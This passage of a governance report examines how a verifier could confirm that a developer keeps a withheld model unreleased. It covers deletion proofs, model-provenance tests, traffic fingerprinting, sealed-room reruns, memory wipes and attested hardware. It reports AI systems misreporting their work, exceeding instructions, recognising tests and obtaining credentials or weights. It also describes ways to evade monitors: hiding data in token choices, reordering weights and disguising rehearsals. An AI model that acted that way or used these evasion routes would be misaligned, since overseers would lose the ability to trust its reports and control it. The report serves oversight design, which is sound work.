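| One byte per weight | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Half a byte per weight | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 11 hours |

Limits on outgoing network traffic can slow the transfer of a model out of a building, but they don't stop someone from carrying it out on a portable drive.

Even an honest developer may not know where all the copies of its model are. Each group of chips that runs the model holds its own copy, engineers make backups, and cloud companies and partners may hold more. In January 2024 a compressed model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. A register of the copies on Mistral's own machines would not have included the customer's copy.

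AI agents could make copies too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 lists research agents obtaining credentials or model weights among its threats. If an agent made a copy that no employee knew about, every employee could sign a statement in good faith that the register was complete when it was not.

### Proving deletion

A developer can go further and delete the model, but regulators currently rely mostly on the company's word that it has done so. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos and to confirm the deletion in a sworn written statement.

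Proof of secure erasure, which Perito and Tsudik described in 2010 for small devices such as sensors, is a stronger method. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, and then sends a key. The device must quickly return a hash of all the data, computed with that key. A device that had kept a terabyte of weights would have no room for the last terabyte of random data, so it could not compute the right hash.

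Filling a 30-terabyte drive at 10 gigabits a second takes under seven hours, and the verifier can fill many drives at once. But the method works only if the verifier knows the drive's true capacity and the drive can't fetch missing data from another machine. Solid-state drives keep some spare space to replace worn-out cells, often about 7%. On a 30-terabyte drive that is 2.1 terabytes, just enough for a trillion weights at two bytes each. Someone could hide a model there only by modifying the drive's software, and the verifier can insist on shredding the drives to rule this out.

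Both methods prove something only about a particular drive, so they cannot show that the model is gone. The developer could already have copied it onto a drive that it never declared. To rule that out, the verifier would have to erase or inspect every storage device the developer could have reached, including those of its partners and staff. No protocol can remove this limit, because erasing one copy has no effect on any other.

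Deleting the declared copies still has some value because it stops employees from launching the model through the normal systems, and a later launch would prove that somebody had lied. But if the company keeps the base model and the training data, it can train a very similar model.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

One step of further training slightly changes almost every weight, so the hash of the weights changes completely. A verifier therefore can't recognise a descendant by its hash and has to measure how similar it is to the stored model, using tests that are sometimes wrong.

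The most reliable tests compare weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang, 2025) describes one that relies on the order of the internal units within a layer. This order can change without affecting the model's answers, as long as each unit's connections move with it. A descendant normally keeps the order of the model it came from, while models that started from separate random weights have unrelated orders. The test measures how similar two models' weights are, then repeatedly shuffles the units of one model and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the chance that the original order gives a closer match than all of 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100.

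Because the verifier sets that threshold, the test has a known false-alarm rate. Among the 210 pairs formed from 21 public models, it identified every related pair, including pairs in which one model had been trained much further. A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units beforehand. To counter this, a second test first matches units by how they respond to the same text. It still worked when a model had been deliberately disguised. Meta had made a smaller model from parts of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the test showed which parts. This second test has no exact false-alarm rate, although in experiments it behaved almost as if it had one.

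The rate of false matches matters when the developer disputes the result. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro model and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The group concluded that Huawei had copied Qwen, which Huawei denied. The correlation is little evidence of copying until someone shows how often unrelated models of similar design score as high.

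A verifier who can't see the weights can compare the models' outputs instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives the suspected parent and child the same prompts and counts how often they choose the same next word. The test compares that count with how often the parent agrees with a set of unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were related, but it missed 10–20% of the related pairs. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, so the error rates may differ for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra.

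*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models remember text from late in training better than text from early on. If a developer shuffled a model's training data randomly, only that model and its descendants should remember the text in a pattern that follows the shuffled order. The researchers tested more than 40 retrained versions of public models. In all but six cases, the odds of an unrelated model showing such a strong pattern were around one in 100 million or less. The test needs the probabilities that the suspected descendant assigns to each word. It also needs the shuffled order of the data, which the developer of a withheld model would have to hand over.

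Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) weakens all of these tests. If a developer trains a new model from random weights on millions of the withheld model's answers, a weight comparison will correctly show that the two have separate origins, even though the new model has learned much of what the old one could do. Output comparisons may detect some similarity, but it fades as the developer mixes in other data, and two models that learned from the same public text are also somewhat alike.

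Distillation can pass on faults as well as abilities. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favor owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model also came to favor owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. A company that trained a new model on carefully filtered answers from a dishonest one might pass on some of the dishonesty if both shared a base model.

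| Test | What the verifier needs | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Both files | Exact | Any change defeats it |
| Weights, by shuffling | Both sets of weights | All related pairs found among 210 | Deliberate reordering, distillation |
| Agreement of outputs | Ability to query both models | 80–90% of related pairs found | Small models only, distillation |
| Memory of training order | Data order and word probabilities | Very strong evidence in all but six of 40-odd cases | Developer must supply the order |

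### Where GPT-6.2 Astra came from

OpenAI has said little about how GPT-6.2 Astra relates to GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it withheld. In September it hoped to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for future GPT-6 models. *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, 24 Chasa's Bulgarian account of the Wall Street Journal's story, adds that the company would not completely abandon work on that model.

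When GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, Bloomberg described it as a new version of Astra that followed a scrapped update. This makes it a successor in the product line but doesn't show which weights OpenAI started from. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the model with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra that customers had been able to use. For example, the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI would most naturally name the parent model in the "Model Data and Training" chapter of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). But the equivalent chapter for GPT-5 in 2025 described only broad types of data, and a verifier would want the parent's hash.

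Fifty days is very short for pretraining a flagship model from scratch, and OpenAI's training pause took up part of that time. Bloomberg reported at the launch that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore probably uses a base model that was already finished or well under way in September. That could be the base of GPT-6.1 Astra or of GPT-6 Astra, which may be the same model.

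The pause is limited evidence of whether work on GPT-6.1 Astra stopped, because OpenAI's reported statements can be read in two ways. 24 Chasa reports that OpenAI said the pause did not affect Astra, which could mean that work on the model continued. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI called Astra "a separate case", which could mean only that the pause was not the reason for cancelling the launch.

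The new model's behaviour also suggests that it may be descended from GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users what it had and hadn't done. According to the system card passages quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. A descendant of GPT-6.1 Astra might well have such a fault. But GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released with GPT-6.2 Astra, had the same fault, so the cause could be a training method OpenAI used on several models.

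OpenAI's statements in September therefore show that it intended to reuse the base, but none of this evidence shows that GPT-6.2 Astra was the result. The table lists the possibilities and the evidence that would distinguish them.

| How OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra | Plain description | What the weights would show | What the company's records would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| It released the withheld weights, perhaps compressed | Renamed | Nearly identical to GPT-6.1 Astra | No training after September |
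| It trained the withheld checkpoint further | Repaired | GPT-6.1 Astra's changes to the base, plus new ones | A training job that loaded the withheld checkpoint |
| It went back to the same base and repeated the later stages | Replaced by a sibling | The same base, with mostly different changes | A training job that loaded the base |
| It used another base | Replaced | Unrelated weights, or the relation between the two bases | A separate pretraining run |
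| It trained another model on GPT-6.1 Astra's answers | Distilled | Possibly nothing | Jobs in which GPT-6.1 Astra wrote training data |

The published weight tests would not distinguish a repaired model from a sibling, since both descend from the same random starting weights. A verifier with all three files could do so by subtraction. Let *A* be the base, *B* the withheld model and *C* the new one, each written as a long list of numbers. Then *B* − *A* is what the later training stages did to the withheld model, and *C* − *A* is what they did to the new one. If OpenAI trained *C* from *B*, then

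*C* − *A* = (*B* − *A*) + (*C* − *B*),

so the new model's changes contain all the old ones. If the repair was as large as the original changes and unrelated to them, the cosine similarity between *B* − *A* and *C* − *A* would be about 0.71, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For siblings it should be much lower. Ilharco and colleagues found in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023) that training one base for different tasks produced changes that were close to unrelated. Siblings that learned similar tasks from similar data would score higher, so the verifier would have to calibrate the test on models whose history is known.

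The training records would be quicker to check. A training job has to load a starting checkpoint, and its settings file names that checkpoint. An embedded evaluator could read the settings for GPT-6.2 Astra, hash the checkpoint named there and compare the result with a hash registered in September. The evaluator could then publish one sentence about the result without revealing anything about either model's design. Distillation would take longer to rule out, because the evaluator would have to trace where the training data came from.

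### Whether releasing a repaired model breaks the promise

If the evaluator found that OpenAI had repaired GPT-6.1 Astra and released the result, some people would call that a broken promise. The public heard that the company had scrapped a model for safety reasons, and seven weeks later most of the same weights were on sale under a higher version number. If a developer may decide for itself when a model is repaired, withholding the model differs from an ordinary delay only in bringing the developer better publicity.

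The opposite view is that developers withhold a model so that they can repair it. OpenAI gave two specific faults as its reasons for withholding, and those reasons no longer apply once the faults are fixed. It also said on the first day that it hoped to reuse the base, so nobody who read the full reports should have expected it to discard the work. A rule that banned every descendant would make withholding very expensive, because one bad result late in training could force the company to discard its whole pretraining run. Developers would respond by testing less or by not disclosing what they found.

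The second view is the more persuasive reading of OpenAI's quoted statements, which contained no promise about descendants. But it depends on whether the repair worked, and the evidence is mixed. According to the passages quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which is encouraging for the fault of exceeding its instructions. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honest reporting. It may still be much better in that respect than GPT-6.1 Astra, the withheld model, but readers would need that model's scores on the same tests to know. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so a good score is weaker evidence that it will behave well with customers.

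A developer could avoid most of this argument by stating its conditions for release when it withholds the model. It would register the checkpoint, name the tests the model failed and the score it needed, and promise not to release any descendant that falls short. Before a launch, an outside evaluator would run those tests on both the registered model and the new one, and publish both sets of scores. The evaluator should keep some of the questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. If the developer also agreed to test every later flagship, whatever its ancestry, the promise would cover distilled and sibling models too, and the verifier would have much less need to prove descent.

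## Monitoring what data centres run and send out

A verifier can use a register of hashes to identify which files contain the withheld model, but not to find out whether anybody is running them. Running a large model takes specialised AI chips, and developers keep most of theirs in large data centres. If a verifier could account for everything those chips did, and all of it was permitted, then none of them were being used to prepare the withheld model for release.

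### Accounting for every chip-hour

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this approach compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, the verifier checks the register, and the data centre shows that too few unconfirmed chip-hours remain for a violation. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, so a data centre with 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours a week. If the verifier has confirmed 16 million, at most 800,000 could have been used for forbidden work. That would be reassuring if the agreement banned very large training runs, which can take tens of millions of chip-hours.

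Companies could begin this monitoring without special equipment. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log every job's chip-hours and owner or user. For inference, the log would also name the model. The company would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Because the log separates customers' requests from internal ones, the auditor could check whether any customer's account had accessed the withheld model.

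Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing could limit the error in the totals to about 6%, even if the company was trying to cheat. That is accurate enough for their purpose of slowing AI research. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on making models more capable from 66% to 20%. But it is far too coarse to detect whether a withheld model is running. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, just fits into the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 6% is 6,000 chips, enough to run 750 copies.

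Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a rule that doesn't mention computing power, such as a delay to internal deployment, needs accounts of how computing power is allocated, because a developer can evade almost any rule by using chips that nobody effectively monitors. This is a good argument for having the accounts, but totals alone can't show that eight chips aren't being used to prepare the withheld model for release. The verifier also needs to know which model ran on which chips, based on evidence that the developer can't simply make up.

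### Fingerprinting the traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to collect such evidence. It hashes everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The developer doesn't want the verifier to read its customers' requests, and the verifier doesn't trust equipment that the developer controls, so the design has to work without a computer that both sides trust:

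1. A customer's request arrives in encrypted form. The data centre's gateway decrypts it and passes it to the device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that a sender could choose freely, because somebody could hide a message there. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses, so neither can control them. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between packets could carry a message too.
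3. A processor that the verifier relies on computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
4. The hashes travel to the verifier along an optical fibre. A splitter, made by fusing glass fibres so that the light divides between them, gives the developer an identical copy. The developer can then confirm that the verifier receives hashes and nothing else.
5. The model's answer leaves through the same device, which hashes it in the same way.
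6. The developer stores the traffic itself, so that it can later produce the contents behind any hash.

The splitters contain no electronics, which makes them much easier than chips for two suspicious parties to inspect.

The storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues considered 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a second. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the developer would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes.

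However, hashes of very short messages would not protect customers' privacy. A model's vocabulary has roughly 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every one in advance and recognise any token sent individually. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

### Repeating a sample in a sealed room

The hashes commit the developer to a record of what it sent and received, but they don't show which model produced the answers. To find out, the verifier has some of the computation rerun. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how this could be done in a sealed computer room inside the developer's own facility.

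The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them into the room over a one-way link. The developer supplies the traffic that produced them and states which model and settings it used. Inside the room, each side's own computers check that the traffic matches the hashes, run the stated model on the same request and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They then check whether the model is on a list of permitted models. If both sides' computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, the verdict need contain only the hashes they checked.

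The list of permitted models is the most useful part of the design for a withheld model. It could include every hash in the developer's register except the withheld model's. Suppose OpenAI ran GPT-6.1 Astra but claimed that GPT-6 Astra had written the answers. Rerunning GPT-6 Astra would soon produce different words, and the check would fail. One of Cankaya's example rules would require models to be approved before any deployment, even inside the company.

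A check can fail even if the developer hasn't cheated. A developer that can't produce the traffic behind a hash fails outright. But if the rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be a false claim, a wrongly recorded setting or a technical fault, and the two sides need to agree beforehand how to find out which. Honest reruns can also differ slightly in rounding, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order. Software can remove this variation if the developer records enough detail, and DeepSeek has published such software for a leading model, with little reported loss of speed.

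Other methods tolerate small rounding differences but still detect larger changes. One version of DiFR, a technique for checking a model's outputs, compares numerical traces from inside the model and can recognise a copy rounded to four bits from two tokens. Developers often compress a model shortly before launch, so a verifier could use this method to detect when a compressed version of the withheld model starts running.

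### What the 2026 paper built and what could leak

Cankaya and colleagues designed the device but did not build it. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. They point out that most of the parts are already in use elsewhere. For example, stock exchanges record traffic with similar taps, and other researchers have rewritten packet headers at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

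They also estimated how much data a developer could smuggle past the device. If the reruns tolerate rounding differences, the developer can hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing between answers that would both pass. For 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster is fully busy and the developer controls every output. Requiring reruns to match exactly would prevent most of this leakage. Faking hardware failures partway through answers would leak only about a kilobit a day.

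A bigger problem for checking release preparation is that a device at the edge of a data centre can stop the results of hidden work from leaving, but can't directly stop the work. Engineers could load the withheld model onto spare chips, send it artificial requests from another machine in the building and measure how fast it answered, and they would need to send almost nothing out.

To catch that, the verifier would have to put taps around each rack or small group of chips. Cankaya leaves the group size for the two sides to negotiate, but smaller groups would make the withheld model easier to notice. At the rates above, a rack of 72 chips sends out at most about 2.5 terabytes of answers a day and takes in far less, so a one-terabyte model arriving from storage would stand out in the rack's incoming traffic.

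### How many checks are enough

If a share *p* of the recorded computations breaks the rule, the chance that *n* random checks find no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, so if *n* checks find nothing, the verifier can be 95% confident that the violating share is below about 3/*n*. For 300 checks, that limit is 1%, whatever the size of the data centre.

Release rehearsals could be a very small share. If they are 0.01% of the workload, 300 checks will almost certainly miss them.

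| Random checks | Upper limit on violations if all checks are clean | Chance of finding a rehearsal that is 0.01% of the workload |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 0.01% is ten chips, slightly more than one copy of a trillion-weight model needs. The last row therefore shows roughly what it takes to detect a single copy that is as busy as the other models.

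A short rehearsal would be harder to find. A fleet of 200,000 chips might answer 17 billion requests a day, and a rehearsal of 10,000 requests would be less than one in a million of them. For a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would need to repeat about 5 million requests, which is only 0.03% of the day's work. For the same chance of finding a rehearsal of *m* requests, the verifier would have to repeat about 3/*m* of the data centre's work, however large the data centre is. A rehearsal of 100 requests would therefore require repeating 3% of the work, which a developer might refuse to pay for.

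These figures assume that the sealed room detects every violation it examines. If it detects only half, the verifier needs twice as many checks. But the verifier needs to catch the developer only once, and Cankaya expects that to deter a developer with much to lose from exposure.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. They prove mathematically, without revealing a registered model's weights, that the model produced an answer, but they are slow to compute. At the speed of one published system, zkLLM, 30,000 proofs for a model with 13 billion weights would occupy 280 chips for a day, and a model as large as GPT-6.1 Astra would presumably need many more chips.

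### Caps on outgoing data

A verifier could also limit how fast data can leave a data centre, but the cap would have to be very low to keep a one-terabyte model inside for years.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 40 megabits a second | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years |
| 1 kilobit a second | 250 years |

A data centre that serves the public could not operate under any of these caps. The one in Cankaya and colleagues' storage estimate sends up to 40 gigabytes a second, enough to send a terabyte in 25 seconds. The verifier would have to apply the cap only to traffic it can't explain with the reruns, or to a separate cluster that holds the withheld model.

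A separate cluster would suit OpenAI's investigation of GPT-6.1 Astra. If the cluster's outside link were limited to 100 kilobits a second, it could carry about 3,000 tokens of plain text a second, far more than a team of researchers could read. The link would be nearly useless for a launch, because at 50 tokens a second per user it could serve only about 60 people at once. Guards would still have to watch for portable drives.

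Scher and Thiergart suggest that caps could also be used to prevent large training runs. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection is enough for answering text requests, but not for efficiently exchanging the much larger updates that large-scale training requires. This would make it hard to pretrain a replacement for the withheld model, but it might not prevent a repair, because the later training stages that shape behaviour can need far fewer chips.

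### Checking what is in memory

A model's weights have to be in the chips' memory while it runs, so a verifier could check what is there. The verifier could ask for randomly chosen pieces of a permitted model and allow too little time to fetch them from another machine. Correct answers would show that the permitted model was in memory, but the withheld model might be there too.

To rule that out, the verifier can apply proof of secure erasure, described earlier for storage drives, to the chips' memory. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports the firm's tests of this method on current AI hardware. The verifier sends a short starting number, and the machine computes a long chain of values from it to fill the memory. The verifier then asks for values from random places in the memory and allows a thousandth of a second for each. In that time, the processor Amodo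 tested could compute about 40,900 hashes, but reconstructing a missing value would take at least 65,536. A machine that answers in time must therefore have stored the value.

From these tests, Amodo estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the tray's 15 terabytes of disks were included. One test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 when Amodo filled it. Amodo expects that less than a gigabyte will remain unwiped, about a thousandth of the space the withheld model would need, but the disks could hold 15 copies. A developer could avoid the longer wait by using trays without disks and keeping its models in separate storage.

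After a wipe, the verifier can watch the developer load only registered models. This shows what the chips hold at that moment, but the developer could load the withheld model an hour later. The verifier would have to repeat the wipes or watch the incoming traffic between them. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of the chips' working time.

### Power meters and undeclared data centres

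Power readings are cheap to collect and reveal little about a company's secrets. If the developer says that the cluster holding the withheld model is switched off, a meter on its power supply can confirm this. Readings are much less informative when the chips are busy. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to distinguish kinds of work by their power consumption if the operator is trying to deceive. An unauthorised test of the withheld model would look like ordinary inference, and eight extra chips among 100,000 would not show up on a meter for the whole building.

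None of these measures covers a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Large ones are hard to hide. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that governments can look for data centres and their power sources in satellite images. Scher and Thiergart still prefer to track the chips, because few companies make them and many small sites can work together as one data centre. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave.

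Such a search could reveal whether a developer was secretly building enough capacity for a public launch. It would provide little evidence about earlier preparation, because eight chips fit in one server, which could be kept in an ordinary office. The AI Futures Project estimated that inspectors might, at best, reduce undeclared chips to about 0.1% of the world's computing power. For every 10 million chips worldwide, that would leave 10,000 undeclared, enough to run more than a thousand copies of the model.

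### How close these tools are to use

Researchers have mostly designed these tools for agreements between governments. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research. One exception was a secure monitoring processor that could be added to existing chips, which they thought would take less than two years to design and test.

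Two large reports followed in 2025. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent layers of verification. Some rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them, and others on people, such as whistleblowers. They warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or lacked thorough testing. Harack, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification would be and still found workable approaches. For the most sensitive computations, however, governments or companies would first have to invest heavily in secure data centres.

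Engineers have since begun to build prototypes. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the results, including the failures. Both projects are tiny compared with a real data centre. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists problems with scaling up, such as whether a split beam of light would still be strong enough to read and whether manufacturers could make enough equipment.

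The tools were still not ready for use in December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert. David argues that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

Researchers also disagree about what to build first. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan would start with inference-only verification. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) defines this as confirming that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Lui accepts that it is useful but warns against devoting most of the field's technical and political effort to it. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

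Inference-only verification would suit a withheld model well. The verifier would leave the model off the permitted list, and the developer couldn't retrain it on the monitored chips. But the developer couldn't train anything else on those chips either, and no leading company would accept that restriction in all its data centres just to prove it was withholding one model. If training continues, the verifier also has to rerun samples of the training and check that no job started from the withheld checkpoint or learned from the withheld model's answers.

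### When staff may still use the model

Repeating a computation can show which model answered a request, but not why somebody made the request. If the developer has promised only not to release the model, its staff may still use it, and much of that use will look like preparation for release. An engineer could test how the model performs under heavy traffic by replaying last week's staff requests, and each replayed request would pass every check.

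Suppose permitted staff use of the withheld model makes up 5% of a company's workload and rehearsals for release make up another 0.01%. Of 30,000 random checks, about 1,500 would find permitted use and about three would find rehearsals. The verifier might recognise those three if the requests came from outside accounts or the model was a newly compressed copy. But companies often have their own staff try products before launch, so a careful developer could rehearse nearly everything without showing either sign.

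Monitoring works much better if the developer promises not to run the model at all. The sealed room then only has to check a model's hash against a list, and one confirmed match proves a violation. If 30,000 checks find no match, the model's share of the recorded work is very probably below 0.01%. Power meters and memory checks also become more useful, because the chips set aside for the model should be off and no other chips should hold its weights.

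A developer that still wanted to study the model could keep it on one small cluster, with a network link of capped bandwidth, and promise not to run it anywhere else. Checking the developer's other chips would be as simple as under a complete ban on running the model. But engineers could compress and tune the model inside the small cluster, so it might move closer to release without breaking the promise or setting off an alarm.

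## Attested hardware and locks on the weights

Network taps check a data centre from outside its chips, and nobody has yet built them at full scale. Many AI chips already on sale can give a verifier a signed report on the software they are running. The same hardware can help lock a model's weights so that the developer can't open them alone. If the lock works, it would prevent release preparation, which monitoring can only detect.

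### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a distant party find out what software a machine is running without having to trust the machine's owner. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
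2. When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the application. Engineers call these hashes measurements. A modified layer can't start before the machine has recorded its hash.
3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report that contains this number and the measurements. The owner can't pass off an old report as new, because it would contain the wrong number.
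4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list. If any of them differ, the verifier refuses to send the machine any data or keys.

To draw up the approved list, the verifier has to know which measurement each piece of software produces. The usual solution is to publish the source code in a form that always compiles to exactly the same file, so that anyone can rebuild it and calculate the hash. A chip's lowest-level firmware is normally secret, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for that part. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) points out that a matching measurement shows that the intended software is running, but not that it is free of flaws or backdoors.

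The software runs in a protected area called a secure enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown, so the machine's administrators can't read the enclave's data with ordinary software tools. The industry calls the whole approach confidential computing.

Measurements normally cover software but not a model's weights, which the software loads afterwards. To prove which model is running, the approved software must also hash the weights and refuse any not on its list.

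### What current chips support and what it costs

Intel and AMD sell processors with secure enclaves, and Nvidia has extended the protection to its AI chips, starting with the H100. Huawei, Graphcore and Google have also built or announced versions, according to Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the lack of support for several AI chips working together as the main limitation. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reported tests on eight linked Nvidia B200s.

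Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran each workload on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection did not slow calculations inside the chips. The delays came from encrypting the traffic between chips and each instruction that the main processor sent to an AI chip. Encrypting the instructions added about 12 millionths of a second to each one. In a simulation of a model producing text, sending 181 separate instructions for each step made the protected machine 2.4 times slower. When the software recorded the whole sequence and replayed it with a single instruction, the slowdown was 4%.

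Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found higher costs on an older chip.

| Workload | Hardware | Measured cost of protection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, well-tuned software | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, badly configured software | One B200 | About 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
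| Training | Eight B200s | About 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, two fairly small models | One H100 | 18–21% more text without protection, and a 22–28% longer wait for the first word with it | Wang and colleagues |

For a developer with 100,000 chips, a 3% loss of output is equivalent to losing 3,000 chips, and a 13% loss is equivalent to losing 13,000. Large training runs depend on traffic between separate machines, and neither study measured this traffic with encryption, so it is still unknown how much protection would slow a flagship model's training.

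### Adding up receipts from every chip

An attestation report is evidence about the machine that signed it, but the claim that nobody is preparing a withheld model for release covers every machine the developer could use. If a developer has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers and 12,499 servers send clean reports, the remaining server could still be running the withheld model.

A server that does report can also leave gaps in the evidence. It could send clean reports on Monday and Friday even if somebody restarted it with other software on Wednesday. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) adds that today's confidential mode doesn't guarantee an accurate account of how much a chip has been used.

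*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware to fill these gaps. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles all data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" would issue signed receipts for the chip's work. Other guarantee processors could combine the receipts into a simpler statement, such as that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the details.

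The receipts would help support a negative claim by supplying the records for compute accounting. The table shows a hypothetical week for a developer with 1,000 chips.

| Use recorded in the receipts | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Running registered models other than the withheld one | 110,000 |
| Training that did not start from the withheld model or use its answers | 40,000 |
| Idle | 15,000 |
| Switched off | 3,000 |
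| Total | 168,000 |

A thousand chips provide 168,000 chip-hours in a week. If the receipts for work that doesn't involve the withheld model add up to that total, they account for every hour. If they came to only 166,656, the missing 1,344 chip-hours would be enough to run eight chips all week.

This method is very demanding. Every chip needs a guarantee processor, and the verifier needs a complete list of chips, because it won't notice if an unlisted chip is missing. Petrie and colleagues expect that governments would have to monitor the factories that make AI chips and register all the powerful ones. The accounts must also be almost exact, because one copy of the model needs so few chips. And the processors must automatically work out whether a long series of calculations amounts to a permitted job. Petrie and colleagues admit that this part has open problems, such as how to stop a developer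 from bringing in the results of unrecorded work disguised as ordinary training data.

They are confident that some version can be built, but think strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years. Like reruns, even a perfect version would have trouble telling a launch rehearsal from permitted staff use.

A log of weight transfers would suit a withheld model better. The guarantee processors could record every transfer and encrypt the weights so that only the intended recipient could read them. The developer could then prove that the weights had gone only to a particular set of chips. The verifier would no longer need to account for every other chip, because a chip that never receives readable weights can't run the model.

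### Splitting the key

A developer could get part of this benefit with existing hardware by encrypting the stored weights and giving up sole control of the key. Without the key, which is typically 256 bits long, a terabyte of encrypted weights is useless. The developer could divide the key among five parties so that any three could reconstruct it. Like the two-person rules for launching nuclear weapons, this would prevent anyone from acting alone.

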